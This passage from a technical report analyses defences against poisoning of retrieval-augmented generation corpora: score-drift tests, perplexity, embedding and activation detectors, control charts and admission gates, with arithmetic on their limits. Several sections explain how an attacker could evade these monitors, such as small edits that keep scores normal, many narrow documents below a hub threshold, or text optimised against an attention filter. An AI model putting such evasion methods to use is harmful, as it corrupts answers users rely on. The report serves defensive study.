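An operator can compare the similarity scores of retrieved documents over thousands of queries to see whether something in the index has changed. The operator can also examine each document for an unusual vector or text. Neither approach requires any one document to be retrieved often, so both might detect an attack spread over too many documents for hub counts to reveal.

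### Three scores for each query

Suppose the shop's system retrieves five documents for a question, with similarities of 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52. The operator could log the top similarity (0.62), the gap between the first and second results (0.04) and the mean of the top five (0.56).

A planted document with a similarity of 0.70 to this question takes first place and pushes out the last document, which raises the top similarity to 0.70, the gap to 0.08 and the mean to 0.596. A planted document with a similarity of 0.54 would take fourth place, leaving the top similarity and the gap unchanged and raising the mean only to 0.564.

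Adding documents cannot lower the top similarity or the mean, because a new document enters the retrieved list only by scoring higher than one already there. The gap can widen or narrow.

### Comparing two windows of queries

Scores vary a lot between harmless questions, so the operator compares a recent window of queries with a baseline window. For each window, let F(t) be the share of queries with a score of t or less. If 50% of the baseline queries had a top similarity of at most 0.60, but only 35% of the recent ones do, the two curves are 0.15 apart at that score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest such distance at any score:

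D = max |F_recent(t) − F_baseline(t)|

Two harmless windows also differ a little by chance. If each holds n queries from the same distribution and n is large, D√(n/2) follows the Kolmogorov distribution. By the formula in *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in physical systems, the chance of exceeding a value w is

2 (e^(−2w²) − e^(−8w²) + e^(−18w²) − …)

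For a 5% chance, only the first term matters. Solving 2e^(−2w²) = 0.05 gives w = 1.358, so the test raises an alarm when

D > 1.358 √(2/n)

This critical value is about 0.061 with 1,000 queries in each window and about 0.006 with 100,000. The same distance can therefore be noise in small windows but strong evidence of a change in large ones. *IDEALEM* (2019) also describes this dependence on sample size for this test.

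A large baseline only partly makes up for a small recent window. With 100,000 baseline queries and 1,000 recent ones, the critical value is 0.043, and a larger baseline can't bring it below that.

### Why breadth helps the detector

Let f be the share of queries whose scores the attack changes. The scores of all other queries stay the same and cancel out when the operator subtracts one curve from the other. Leaving sampling noise aside, this gives

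D = f × d

where d is the KS distance between the affected queries' scores with and without the attack. Since d cannot exceed 1, the attack moves the whole distribution by at most f.

The third column of the table gives the distance that the test would detect at least 96% of the time for each window size. If d were 1, this would also be the smallest share of queries an attack could affect and still be caught that reliably. Otherwise, the share would have to be larger.

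| Queries in each window | 5% critical value | Distance detected at least 96% of the time | Time to fill one window at 2,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.10 | half a day |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 50 days |

Spreading the attack over many documents does not reduce f. In the 2023 experiments, fifty passages together reached 94% of financial questions, which would give f = 0.94 for a score that covers the top 20 results. A d of 0.11 would be enough to detect that attack reliably with 1,000 queries. Detecting an attack on 1% of queries would require a window of 100,000 queries and a d close to 1. A shop with 2,000 queries a day would take 50 days to fill that window and would be giving poisoned answers in the meantime.

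Some attacks produce a d close to 1. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied an attack on medical question answering in which each planted document consists of a likely question followed by the attacker's text. With Contriever, one set of exam questions averaged an inner product of 0.98 with their five nearest clean documents and 3.49 with themselves. A related test found that adding other text to a question hardly changed its inner product with the original, so a planted document would score more than three times as high as the usual results. However, the attack is targeted, so f depends on how many users ask the chosen questions.

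Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the comparison to several scores at once, or to whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when two items are similar. For items x and x′ from one window and y and y′ from the other,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two windows come from the same distribution, items resemble those in the other window about as much as those in their own, and the MMD is close to zero. The MMD equals f, the fraction of queries affected, times the distance for the affected queries alone, so broader attacks are again easier to detect.

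### What the arithmetic assumes

The 5% false positive rate holds only if harmless scores have the same distribution in both windows. New products or a holiday sale can change the scores without any attack, and a very large window makes the test sensitive to even small changes. Even if nothing changed, an operator who ran the test once a day would get about 18 false alarms a year for each score.

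The queries must also be independent. If every question appeared ten times in a window, 1,000 queries would carry only as much information as 100. Chance alone would then push D above 0.19 in 5% of comparisons, and a threshold of 0.061 would cause constant false alarms. The operator must also record the baseline before an attack starts, because an attack already under way causes no change from that baseline.

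An operator can remove the variation in users' questions by rerunning a fixed set of sentinel queries after each update. As long as the retriever stays the same, any change in the scores comes from the documents. The critical values above don't apply to repeated queries, but the operator can count how many queries got different scores.

### How a broad attack can keep its scores normal

An attack can escape detection even if it affects every query. If it doesn't change the distribution of scores for the affected queries, d is zero, and so D = f × d is also zero.

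An attacker who can edit existing documents could come close to this. Changing "30 days" to "3 days" on the shop's returns page would barely alter its embedding, so the page would be retrieved for the same questions with almost the same scores. Similar edits throughout the collection could spoil most answers without detectably changing the score distribution.

An attacker who can only add documents has less freedom, because a planted document that enters the top five always raises the mean, but the rise can be tiny. If planted documents raise every query's mean by 0.004, as in the example with the fourth-placed document, and the means follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, D would be only 0.02, even with f = 1. An operator would usually miss the attack with windows of 1,000 queries but would almost certainly detect it with windows of 100,000. The attacker could reduce the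 rise further with documents that barely outscore the fifth result, though the model would still have the four better matches in its context.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested this kind of window-level score monitoring against a broad attack, so its recall and false positive rate in practice are unknown. The closest work is *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024), which applies the two-sample KS test to batches of RAG queries to show an operator when users have started asking about things the collection doesn't cover. It also uses a related test on single queries and suggests generating artificial questions when no suitable real ones are available, but warns that the false positive rate then no longer has a guaranteed limit. An operator who built a score baseline from artificial questions would face the same problem.

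*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a production service that uses the two-sample KS test to detect changes in the data of deployed models. The service also offers a test for whether two means differ by more than a margin the operator chooses. This would help with large windows, where small harmless changes could otherwise raise an alarm.

Some recent work on RAG defences does not cover broad attacks. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence against documents with false facts, excludes from its scope attacks that flood a corpus with irrelevant passages and attacks that use the retriever's gradients, as the 2023 attack did.

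### The defences tried in 2023

Studies of individual documents offer more evidence. Zhong and colleagues tested two defences against their own broad attack, using Contriever and Natural Questions.

One uses a language model to measure how unlikely a text is. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability of p_i, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. Zhong and colleagues used the average log probability, which ranks texts the same way. Computed with GPT-2, this score separated ten planted passages from ordinary Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. They did not set a threshold or report a false positive rate.

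The other defence limits the length of document vectors, since the planted passages had unusually long ones. Zhong and colleagues shortened any vector longer than a limit α to length α. The formula printed in their paper has the fraction upside down and would lengthen those vectors. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top 20, and how often the right passage did when there was no attack.

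| Limit α | Attack success (%) | Retrieval accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Close to 0 (same ranking as cosine similarity) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Clipping doesn't flag anything, so it has no false positive rate, but it lowers accuracy when there is no attack. At a limit of 1.75, the system found the right passage for about 114 fewer of the 3,452 test questions, a drop of 3.3 percentage points.

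The attack success rates in the lower rows apply to passages built for a system without clipping. An attacker who knew about the limit could optimise the direction of a passage's embedding instead of its length, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this. Clipping does not help systems that already rank by cosine similarity.

Vector length is also an unreliable warning sign with other retrievers. Xian and colleagues found that a filter based on it detected over 95% of their planted documents with Contriever but fewer than 50% with two retrievers for scientific and medical text. They suggest that the filter works with Contriever because longer texts get longer vectors. If so, it partly measures text length and could also flag harmless documents of unusual length. They report no false positive rate for the filter.

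### Measuring distance from clean documents

Xian and colleagues proposed a detector in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call their attack universal because the attacker can attach almost any text to a question. In this report's terms, the attack is targeted because the attacker chooses the questions.

The detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average while allowing for how much vectors normally vary in each direction. Suppose clean vectors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A document 0.05 from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of (0.05/0.1)² = 0.25. The same difference in the second direction gives (0.05/0.01)² = 25, which is far more suspicious.

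The operator first gathers a set of clean documents for the queries that need protection. Their mean vector is μ and their covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary in every direction, is S. A document with embedding x gets the score

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), with Σ = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S) is the total variance and I is the identity matrix. With hundreds of dimensions and a limited number of documents, S can be impossible to invert, or its inverse can be unstable. The second term fixes this by mixing in a small, equal amount of variance in every direction, and β sets that amount.

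Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores. They report detection rates above 98% across the medical tests and above 95% for PoisonedRAG, an earlier targeted attack. The detection rate fell slightly as β grew, from 99% at β = 0.001 to between 95% and 98% at β = 0.2.

The paper does not report a false positive rate on new harmless documents. The threshold flags about 5% of the clean documents used to build the detector, and the rate on new ones is probably higher, because μ and S were fitted to those same clean documents. Even 5% would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the two million PubMed abstracts the paper used.

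The detector also depends on knowing which queries to protect. Against a broad attack, the clean set would have to represent the whole collection. Its documents would then vary much more, so fewer planted documents might stand out, though Xian and colleagues did not test this.

### Isolation forests on a public-sector collection

An isolation forest scores documents by how easy they are to separate from the rest. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the documents at a random value of it. A document far from the others usually takes fewer splits to isolate than one in a crowded area. The average number of splits over many trees gives the anomaly score.

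In *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) tested this method on the embeddings of Swedish public-sector documents. They planted texts containing hidden instructions or hate speech but did not optimise them for retrieval, so the test involved neither a broad nor a targeted attack in the sense used here.

On the larger of two collections, the isolation forest flagged 22.7% of the planted texts with hidden instructions (68 of 300) and 21.4% of the harmless documents (about 3,500 false alarms). On the smaller collection, both rates were 8.7%. When the planted texts were hate speech, the method flagged harmless documents slightly more often than planted ones.

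HDBSCAN, a clustering method, did better in one of its four tests, where it flagged 49.6% of the hate speech and 24.6% of the harmless documents. Classifiers trained to recognise hidden instructions reached 64% recall on the larger collection with a 1% false positive rate, but their false positive rate was 10.1% on the smaller one. They also don't work against attacks they were not trained to recognise.

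A harmful text can have an ordinary embedding. The embedding mostly reflects a document's subject and style, and a false or abusive document can share both with its neighbours. A detector that flags documents far from the centre of the cone of embeddings would even give a broad hub a low anomaly score if the hub lies near that centre.

### The five detectors in Semantic Chameleon

The results of such detectors also depend heavily on the collection. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, compared 67,941 documents from a computer security forum with 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attack was targeted and planted documents in pairs, one with mostly legitimate text related to the subject and the other with the harmful instructions.

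Thornton describes five detectors and calls the results exploratory. One measures each document's distance from the average embedding of the corpus. Another looks for rare words, and a third looks for documents that are retrieved together unusually often. A fourth would flag a document that is suddenly retrieved after a long quiet period, but Thornton did not test it because that requires records from a system in use.

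The fifth, query pattern differential (QPD), compares how often a document comes up for sensitive and for benign queries:

QPD = sensitive frequency / (sensitive frequency + benign frequency)

A document retrieved for 40% of sensitive queries and no benign ones has a QPD of 1, which Thornton treats as a sign of a targeted attack. The table gives each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

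| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that come up together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

Every detector did worse on the security forum. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common in discussions of computer security, so the planted documents stood out less.

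At a false positive rate of 0.01%, QPD found 66.7% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the forum. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rare-word detector found 100% on Wikipedia and 66.7% on the forum. All four detection rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests the test used very few planted documents.

The rare-word results for the forum are also inconsistent. Finding two-thirds of the planted documents with 68 false alarms would give an F1 score of at least 0.05, five times the reported best.

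Thornton reports 6.8 alerts a day for QPD on the forum and 9.7 on Wikipedia. These numbers equal the false positive rate multiplied by the number of documents, so they count the false alarms from one scan of the whole corpus. They would be daily figures only if the operator scanned it every day.

QPD is poorly suited to detecting broad attacks, because a document that comes up equally often for sensitive and benign queries has a QPD of 0.5. In one of Thornton's own tests, on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, planted documents came up for 92% to 100% of the benign queries on average. Even if they had also come up for every sensitive query, their QPD would have been no more than about 0.52, so an operator looking for values near 1 would not have flagged them.

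Thornton mainly recommends combining embeddings with BM25 word matching. On the security forum, this cut the share of attacks in which both planted documents reached the top results from 38% to zero. When the attacker optimised for both methods, the share was 100% in a sample of 2,000 documents. Thornton counted only 20% to 44% of these attacks as successful because the others also came up for too many benign queries, which would not matter to an attacker who wants to affect many queries.

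### Fluent poisoned text

Perplexity filters work well on strings of broken words, so later attackers made their text more natural. In response, *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, since a document may combine ordinary prose with an optimised string. If both halves are gibberish, the difference between them can be small, so the method also checks the higher of the two perplexities. It sets its threshold for the difference using a random sample of the operator's documents. Neither check helps detect a poisoned document if both halves are fluent.

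*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured how much fluent text weakens detection. It compared Qian's attack with the 2023 method, PoisonedRAG and a more fluent attack called GASLITE. All four attacks, including the 2023 method, were targeted here, with one planted document per question. The table shows the percentage of planted documents that each check detected.

| Check | 2023 method | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | Qian's attack |
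|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3 | 71.4 | 24.6 | 14.2 |
| Detector trained on the 2023 method | 67.8 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 34.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 31.6 |
| Human reviewers | 83.3 | 56.7 | – | 14.7 |

Only the human review has a measured false positive rate. Reviewers flagged 11 of 150 harmless documents (7.3%) and 22 of 150 documents from Qian's attack, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). The perplexity check's rate must be slightly below 5%, because the 95th percentile for harmless Natural Questions passages was 48.6. The rates for the other three checks are missing, so their higher recall on fluent text does not show that they are better detectors.

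The perplexity check has a recall of 8.7% and a false positive rate of nearly 5%, which is barely better than flagging documents at random. Qian's corpus had 361,000 passages, and the 3,452 planted documents made up just under 1% of it. The check would flag about 300 of them along with about 17,000 to 18,000 harmless passages, so its precision would be about 2%.

A perplexity threshold also doesn't carry over between collections. Thornton gives typical GPT-2 perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. A limit of 50, which suits Wikipedia passages, would therefore flag most technical manuals.

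These results don't show that one fluent document can be a broad hub. When Qian made a single document for a group of related questions, it reached the top ten for 76.3% of the questions in groups of two and 58.4% in groups of five. Unrelated questions would probably be even harder to cover with one document.

However, an attacker can also affect a wide range of questions by planting many targeted documents. Qian's planted documents, each written for a different question, reached the top ten for 84.6% of the test questions. None of them had to be a hub, and the perplexity check would have missed more than 90% of them. The attacker would have to predict what users ask and get thousands of documents into the index. An operator comparing windows of retrieval scores might still notice the attack, because f would be 0.846, but Qian did not test this.

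## Detecting an attack from the system's answers

A planted document does harm by changing the system's answers, even if its text and retrieval score look ordinary. An operator can look for that change by tracking rates over many answers, such as the share of refusals. Other detectors examine each answer separately and can block it before the user sees it.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a rate over successive windows and marks the limit that normal variation should rarely exceed. Suppose the shop's assistant normally refuses 4% of questions because the help pages don't cover them, and the operator counts refusals in windows of n = 1,000 answers. If the answers are independent and each has a probability p = 0.04 of being a refusal, the standard deviation of the refusal rate is

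σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062

or 0.62 percentage points. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate, which is about 5.9%. Chance alone pushes about one harmless window in 400 over that limit. With 2,000 questions a day, the shop would get one or two false alarms a year.

If an attack makes the model refuse a share f of all queries, and the rest keep their normal refusal rate, the new rate is

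f + (1 − f) × 0.04

An attack on 10% of queries raises the rate to 13.6%, which exceeds the chart's limit in the first full window, after half a day. An attack on 1% raises it to only about 5.0%, so most windows stay below the limit. About one in ten would exceed it by chance, so the operator would wait five days on average for an alarm.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small but lasting changes sooner by carrying each window's excess over to the next:

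S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − K)

Here x_t is the rate in window t and μ is the normal rate. K is an allowance for noise, usually half the rise the operator wants to detect. The sum never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset the rise from a later attack. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit H.

To detect a rise from 4% to 5%, the operator sets K to 0.5 percentage points, so only the part of each rate above 4.5% adds to the sum. In this example, H is 2 percentage points and an attack on 1% of queries begins in the second window.

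| Window | Refusal rate (%) | Rate minus 4.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

No window reaches 5.9%, but the sum passes 2 in the sixth window. With these settings, the CUSUM would take about five windows on average to detect the attack, half as long as the control chart, with about as many false alarms. These figures are calculated, not measured on a working system, and they assume that the normal refusal rate stays at 4%, which a model upgrade, for example, could change.

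### Attacks that cause refusals

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three "jamming" attacks, which plant documents to make the model answer chosen questions with a phrase such as "I don't know". The first puts an instruction to refuse in the document, the second has a language model write the document, and the third optimises the text without access to the target model's internals. The attacks caused refusals for 59% to 87% of the chosen questions on Natural Questions and 80% to 100% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

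After Zhang and colleagues added more passages with the right answer to Natural Questions, the attacks' success rates fell sharply, to between 1% and 5%.

Even an attack this weak could show up on the shop's control chart if it covered every question. With a success rate of 1%, the refusal rate would be 5.0%, which the chart would usually miss. With success rates of 3% and 5%, it would be 6.9% and 8.8%, well above the limit. But an attacker using these methods would need separate documents for each question, so covering most of what customers ask would take a very large number of documents.

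The benchmark also included three attacks that cause refusals only when a query contains a trigger. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, the method of Xue and colleagues 35%, and Phantom 0%. The more users happen to include the trigger, the more such an attack raises the overall refusal rate.

### Why confident wrong answers can go unnoticed

Many operators also score how well the retrieved text supports each answer. This score falls when the model invents something that is not in the documents, but it may not fall when the documents themselves are false. If a planted page lists a 3-day return period for shoes and the assistant repeats it, the answer is fully supported. The model also has no reason to refuse, so the refusal rate and the support score can both stay normal while most answers are wrong.

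Comparing answers from several models may not help if they all read the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three language models from different vendors answer from the same retrieved text and used their agreement as a safeguard. In a test where the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time, agreement still reached 0.96 because the same poisoned text had misled all three models.

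User complaints come from outside the system, so false documents can't make them look normal. But few users complain, and many can't tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose 0.5% of answers normally lead to a complaint, which puts the three-sigma limit for 1,000 answers at about 1.2%. If an attack spoils 10% of answers and one affected user in 20 complains, the complaint rate rises to 1.0%, still below the limit.

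An attack that only fills the top-k with nonsense is easier to notice. The model then has little useful text to draw on, so it may refuse more often or answer from its training data, which would lower the support scores.

### Test questions with known answers

The operator can catch confident wrong answers by regularly asking the system a fixed set of questions with known answers. Suppose the shop has 500 such questions and the assistant normally gets 90% of them right. The standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so an alarm threshold three standard deviations below normal is about 86%. An attack that spoils 10% of answers cuts accuracy to 81% and triggers the alarm.

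An attack on 1% of queries lowers accuracy only from 90% to 89.1%, which looks normal, but the operator can compare each answer with the one from the previous run. Of the 450 questions that the assistant used to get right, four or five would have wrong answers, and someone could read those answers and trace them to the retrieved documents. The comparison works best if the model gives the same answer when nothing has changed, because random variation would add harmless changes to check.

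The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a test question will usually reveal an attack that covers it. Seven targeted attacks cut accuracy on the chosen Natural Questions items to between 1% and 33%. Accuracy stayed at 99% under Phantom, an attack that failed, so the questions were easy for the system when an attack didn't succeed.

The test questions must cover the same subjects as users' questions, and the operator should keep them secret so an attacker can't avoid them. The operator also has to update the expected answers, or a genuine change to the returns policy will look like an attack. Asking all 500 questions daily would increase the shop's load by a quarter.

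### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The detector takes the activations of every layer at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer, and a small neural network turns them into a vector. During training, the network learns to place the vectors of correct answers near each other and far from those of poisoned ones. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

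Across five language models and three sets of questions, RevPRAG flagged between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers. Its false positive rate averaged 2.0% over the 15 combinations of model and question set and ranged from 0.1% to 7.0%, although Tan and colleagues summarise it as close to 1%. At 2.0%, the shop would get about 40 false alarms a day. The false positive rate reached 7.5% in a separate test with other retrievers.

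The check takes about 0.002 seconds per answer. It requires access to the model's activations, which operators who use a model through a company's API usually don't have. The tests used open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

RevPRAG also needs examples of poisoned answers for training, so it could miss attacks that affect the activations differently. It performed about equally well on poisoned text written in three ways, including the 2023 method of Zhong and colleagues. But its harmless examples were all correct answers based on accurate documents. A real system also refuses questions and makes ordinary mistakes, and Tan and colleagues did not measure how often RevPRAG would flag these refusals and mistakes. As Mohanty and colleagues point out, nobody tested RevPRAG against an attacker trying to evade it.

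### Attention concentrated on one document

A language model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that if one false document overrides several accurate ones, the answer must draw on it unusually heavily. They say attention takes little compute to check and is a useful clue to which document caused the answer, but they don't claim that it is proof.

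The filter adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each retrieved document, converts the totals to percentages, and computes their variance. If ten documents each get 10%, the variance is zero. If one gets 26% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 28.4. When the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the document with the most attention. It repeats the test until the variance is low enough or it has removed the maximum number of documents the operator allows.

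The threshold of 26.2 is the mean variance for clean document sets plus one standard deviation, measured with one model on one set of questions. Choudhary and colleagues set it low because losing one accurate document out of ten rarely changes the answer. The filter therefore removed at least one document from 24% of clean sets on average, and from 36% on Natural Questions. Without an attack, overall accuracy dropped by 4 to 6 percentage points.

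For attacks that succeeded against an undefended system, the filter removed the poisoned document 86% of the time on average. In another test, a detector received a clean set and a poisoned set for the same question and flagged the one with the higher variance as poisoned. It was right 78% of the time, but an operator never has a clean set to compare with.

The method takes some added computation because it measures attention once to sort the documents and again after sorting, although Choudhary and colleagues say it needs no extra passes through the model. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public, the researchers used a smaller open model to compute the scores.

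Attacks designed with knowledge of the filter searched for text that would produce the false answer without drawing too much attention. They succeeded in up to 35% of cases, and 22% on average, on samples of 20 questions. Optimising one document took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours on average. Poisoning 1,000 questions this way, one after another, would take 72 to 215 days, so a broad attack would need a much faster method or many more processors.

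### Removing one document at a time

The second layer of *RAGuard* tests each document's influence directly. The model answers once with all k retrieved documents, then once more for each document with that document left out. Each document i gets the score

A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH_i)

Here s_i is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, one generated with all the documents and one without document i. ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when document i is removed. If removing a document gives a similarity of 0.6 and lowers the uncertainty by 0.2, the document's score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The system discards the document with the highest score.

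This works with any model whose output token probabilities are available, but it requires generating k + 1 answers per question, or six when k is 5. Running the shorter versions as a batch reduces the wait.

In tests on Natural Questions, up to 10.1% of attacks succeeded without filtering, and none succeeded with it. However, each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. Even if none of 33 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be almost 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The tests also didn't include attackers who try to evade the filter.

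Removing harmless documents can make retrieval worse. If a passage is the only one with the fact that answers a question, removing it changes the answer, so the passage gets a high score. In the test with 30% poisoning, the share of questions with the right passage in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4%.

The method can also miss false answers that closely resemble the true one. For example, "3 days" and "30 days" may have similar embeddings, so the score could stay low even though the difference matters a lot to a customer.

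### Words that recur across documents

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for several documents that push the same answer. Their detector, TRACE, measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write a stock phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding x_i in a text x, and a phrase y, the influence is the length of the gradient

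‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, taken with respect to x_i

which shows how much the probability would change if the embedding changed slightly. TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each of five retrieved documents. It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If a word or phrase recurs in at least four documents, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of the stock phrase. It raises an alarm if some influential token then recurs in at least three documents.

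With these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of the poisoned sets and 13% of the clean ones. A stricter setting lowered the false positive rate to 7.7%. The check took about one second per question on two models and nine seconds on a third, and it can run before the model answers.

Accurate documents also agree with each other, which can cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with three models on 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the right answer, and it raised an alarm in 39% of the trials. They recommend it as a first screen because false alarms would outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Their main experiments did not include attackers who adapt to TRACE, and they note that it may miss attacks that word the false answer differently in each document.

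### When most of the retrieved documents are poisoned

Nearly all these tests used targeted attacks. A broad attack can affect a single answer in the same way if one planted document reaches the top-k and overrides the other retrieved documents. But if many planted documents serve the same purpose, as in the attack by Geng and colleagues, they can also fill most of the top-k.

The attention filter fails in that case. If five poisoned documents out of ten each get 15% of the attention and five clean ones each get 5%, the variance is 25, just below the threshold, although the poisoned text receives three quarters of the attention. If all ten are poisoned and get equal attention, the variance is zero. Leave-one-out scoring fails once two documents support the same false answer, because removing either one changes little. *RAGuard* proposes removing documents one after another to break up such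 groups, but reports no results for this.

TRACE has the opposite weakness. It needs several documents that agree, so it works well when the list is full of poisoned text but can miss a single planted document. RevPRAG detected at least 97% of poisoned answers whether the attacker had planted one text per question or five, enough to fill the list. This makes it the best of the four for detecting broad attacks, provided the operator can read the activations and has suitable training examples.

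A defence that relies on most retrieved documents being accurate may fail well before half of them are poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues expected the later layers of their defence to work until 50% of the retrieved documents were poisoned. The measured limits for their three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. In one test, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one document in five was poisoned, and on 42% when two in five were.

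An operator can also plot the output of a single-answer detector on a control chart. The table is based on windows of 1,000 answers and an attack on 10% of queries. It assumes each detector performs as well as it did in its published tests and that the attack in the first row causes refusals.

| Signal | Flagged without an attack (%) | Three-sigma limit (%) | Flagged during the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
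| Refusals | 4.0 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| RevPRAG | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| TRACE | 13.2 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| Attention filter | 24.0 | 28.1 | 30.2 |

The attention filter would flag 480 of the shop's answers on a normal day, which is far too many to review, but an operator could still detect this attack in most windows from the total number of flags. This works only if the planted documents are a minority of those retrieved for each affected query. If they filled the whole list and shared the attention equally, the filter would flag none of those answers, and its overall flag rate would drop to 21.6%. An operator who watches only for increases would miss the drop, and it is small enough to look like random variation.

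## How narrow an attack must be to stay below the alarm threshold

An admission gate limits how many queries each new document can reach. To spoil answers across a whole system without triggering the gate, an attacker has to plant more documents, each with a narrower reach, and the alarm threshold determines how many are needed.

### How many documents a broad attack needs

Suppose the gate admits only documents with a hub rate below t. Over Q queries, each admitted document appears in fewer than t × Q result lists, so m documents fill fewer than m × t × Q places. Putting a planted document in front of a share f of all queries takes at least f × Q places, and therefore

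f < m × t

If the attacker wants j planted documents in each affected list, the limit falls to m × t / j.

The gate that Pathak and Sharma tested has a threshold of 0.0007, or 0.07% of queries. To reach half of all queries while keeping each document below that threshold, an attacker needs at least 715 documents (0.5 / 0.0007 = 714.3), or 0.7% of their 100,000-document corpus. Filling all ten places in the results for those queries takes at least 7,143 documents, or 7% of the corpus. The fifty passages that reached 94% of financial questions in the 2023 experiments would reach less than 3.5% if each had to stay below this threshold.

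The real minimum is somewhat higher because the threshold is just under four sentinels, so an admitted document can reach at most three. Reaching half of the sentinels takes 929 documents. Even this figure assumes that every document reaches exactly three sentinels and that no two documents reach the same one.

A looser threshold makes a broad attack cheaper:

| Threshold | Documents needed to reach half of all queries | Documents needed to fill all ten places for half of all queries |
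|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 715 | 7,143 |
| 0.3% (17 of 5,571 sentinels) | 164 | 1,639 |
| 1% | 51 | 501 |

The threshold in the middle row would let through about 99% of natural hubs. An operator who chose it to avoid false alarms on those hubs would cut the attacker's minimum by more than three quarters.

The gate measures a document's hub rate when the document enters the index. Later additions can only lower that rate, because they can take the document's places in the search results, but deletions can raise it. After removing many documents, an operator would need to recheck the rest.

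### When users' questions differ from the sentinel queries

The arithmetic is based on sentinel queries, so it applies to users only if their questions resemble the sentinels. Pathak and Sharma compared the gate's scores with retrieval counts over all the questions in their collection. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.77 with their usual sentinels, 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels, and 0.98 when every question served as a sentinel. Using more sentinels adds little computing time, since scoring a document against the full set still took less than half a millisecond.

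Small subjects are harder to protect. The Covid-19 part of the corpus had only 50 queries, so a planted hub could dominate that subject while reaching too few sentinels for the gate to block it.

The gate also gives every sentinel the same weight, although some questions are far more common than others. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers ask where their parcel is, and one sentinel represents that question. A document that reaches only this sentinel has a hub rate of 0.02%, but 5% of customers would see an answer based on it. If 20 common questions made up half of the traffic, an attacker could reach half of all customers with 20 documents instead of the 715 documents in the table.

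The shop could weight each sentinel question by how often customers ask it. The parcel document would then score 5% and fail the check, but so would every legitimate new page about parcels.

### Watching the number of uploads

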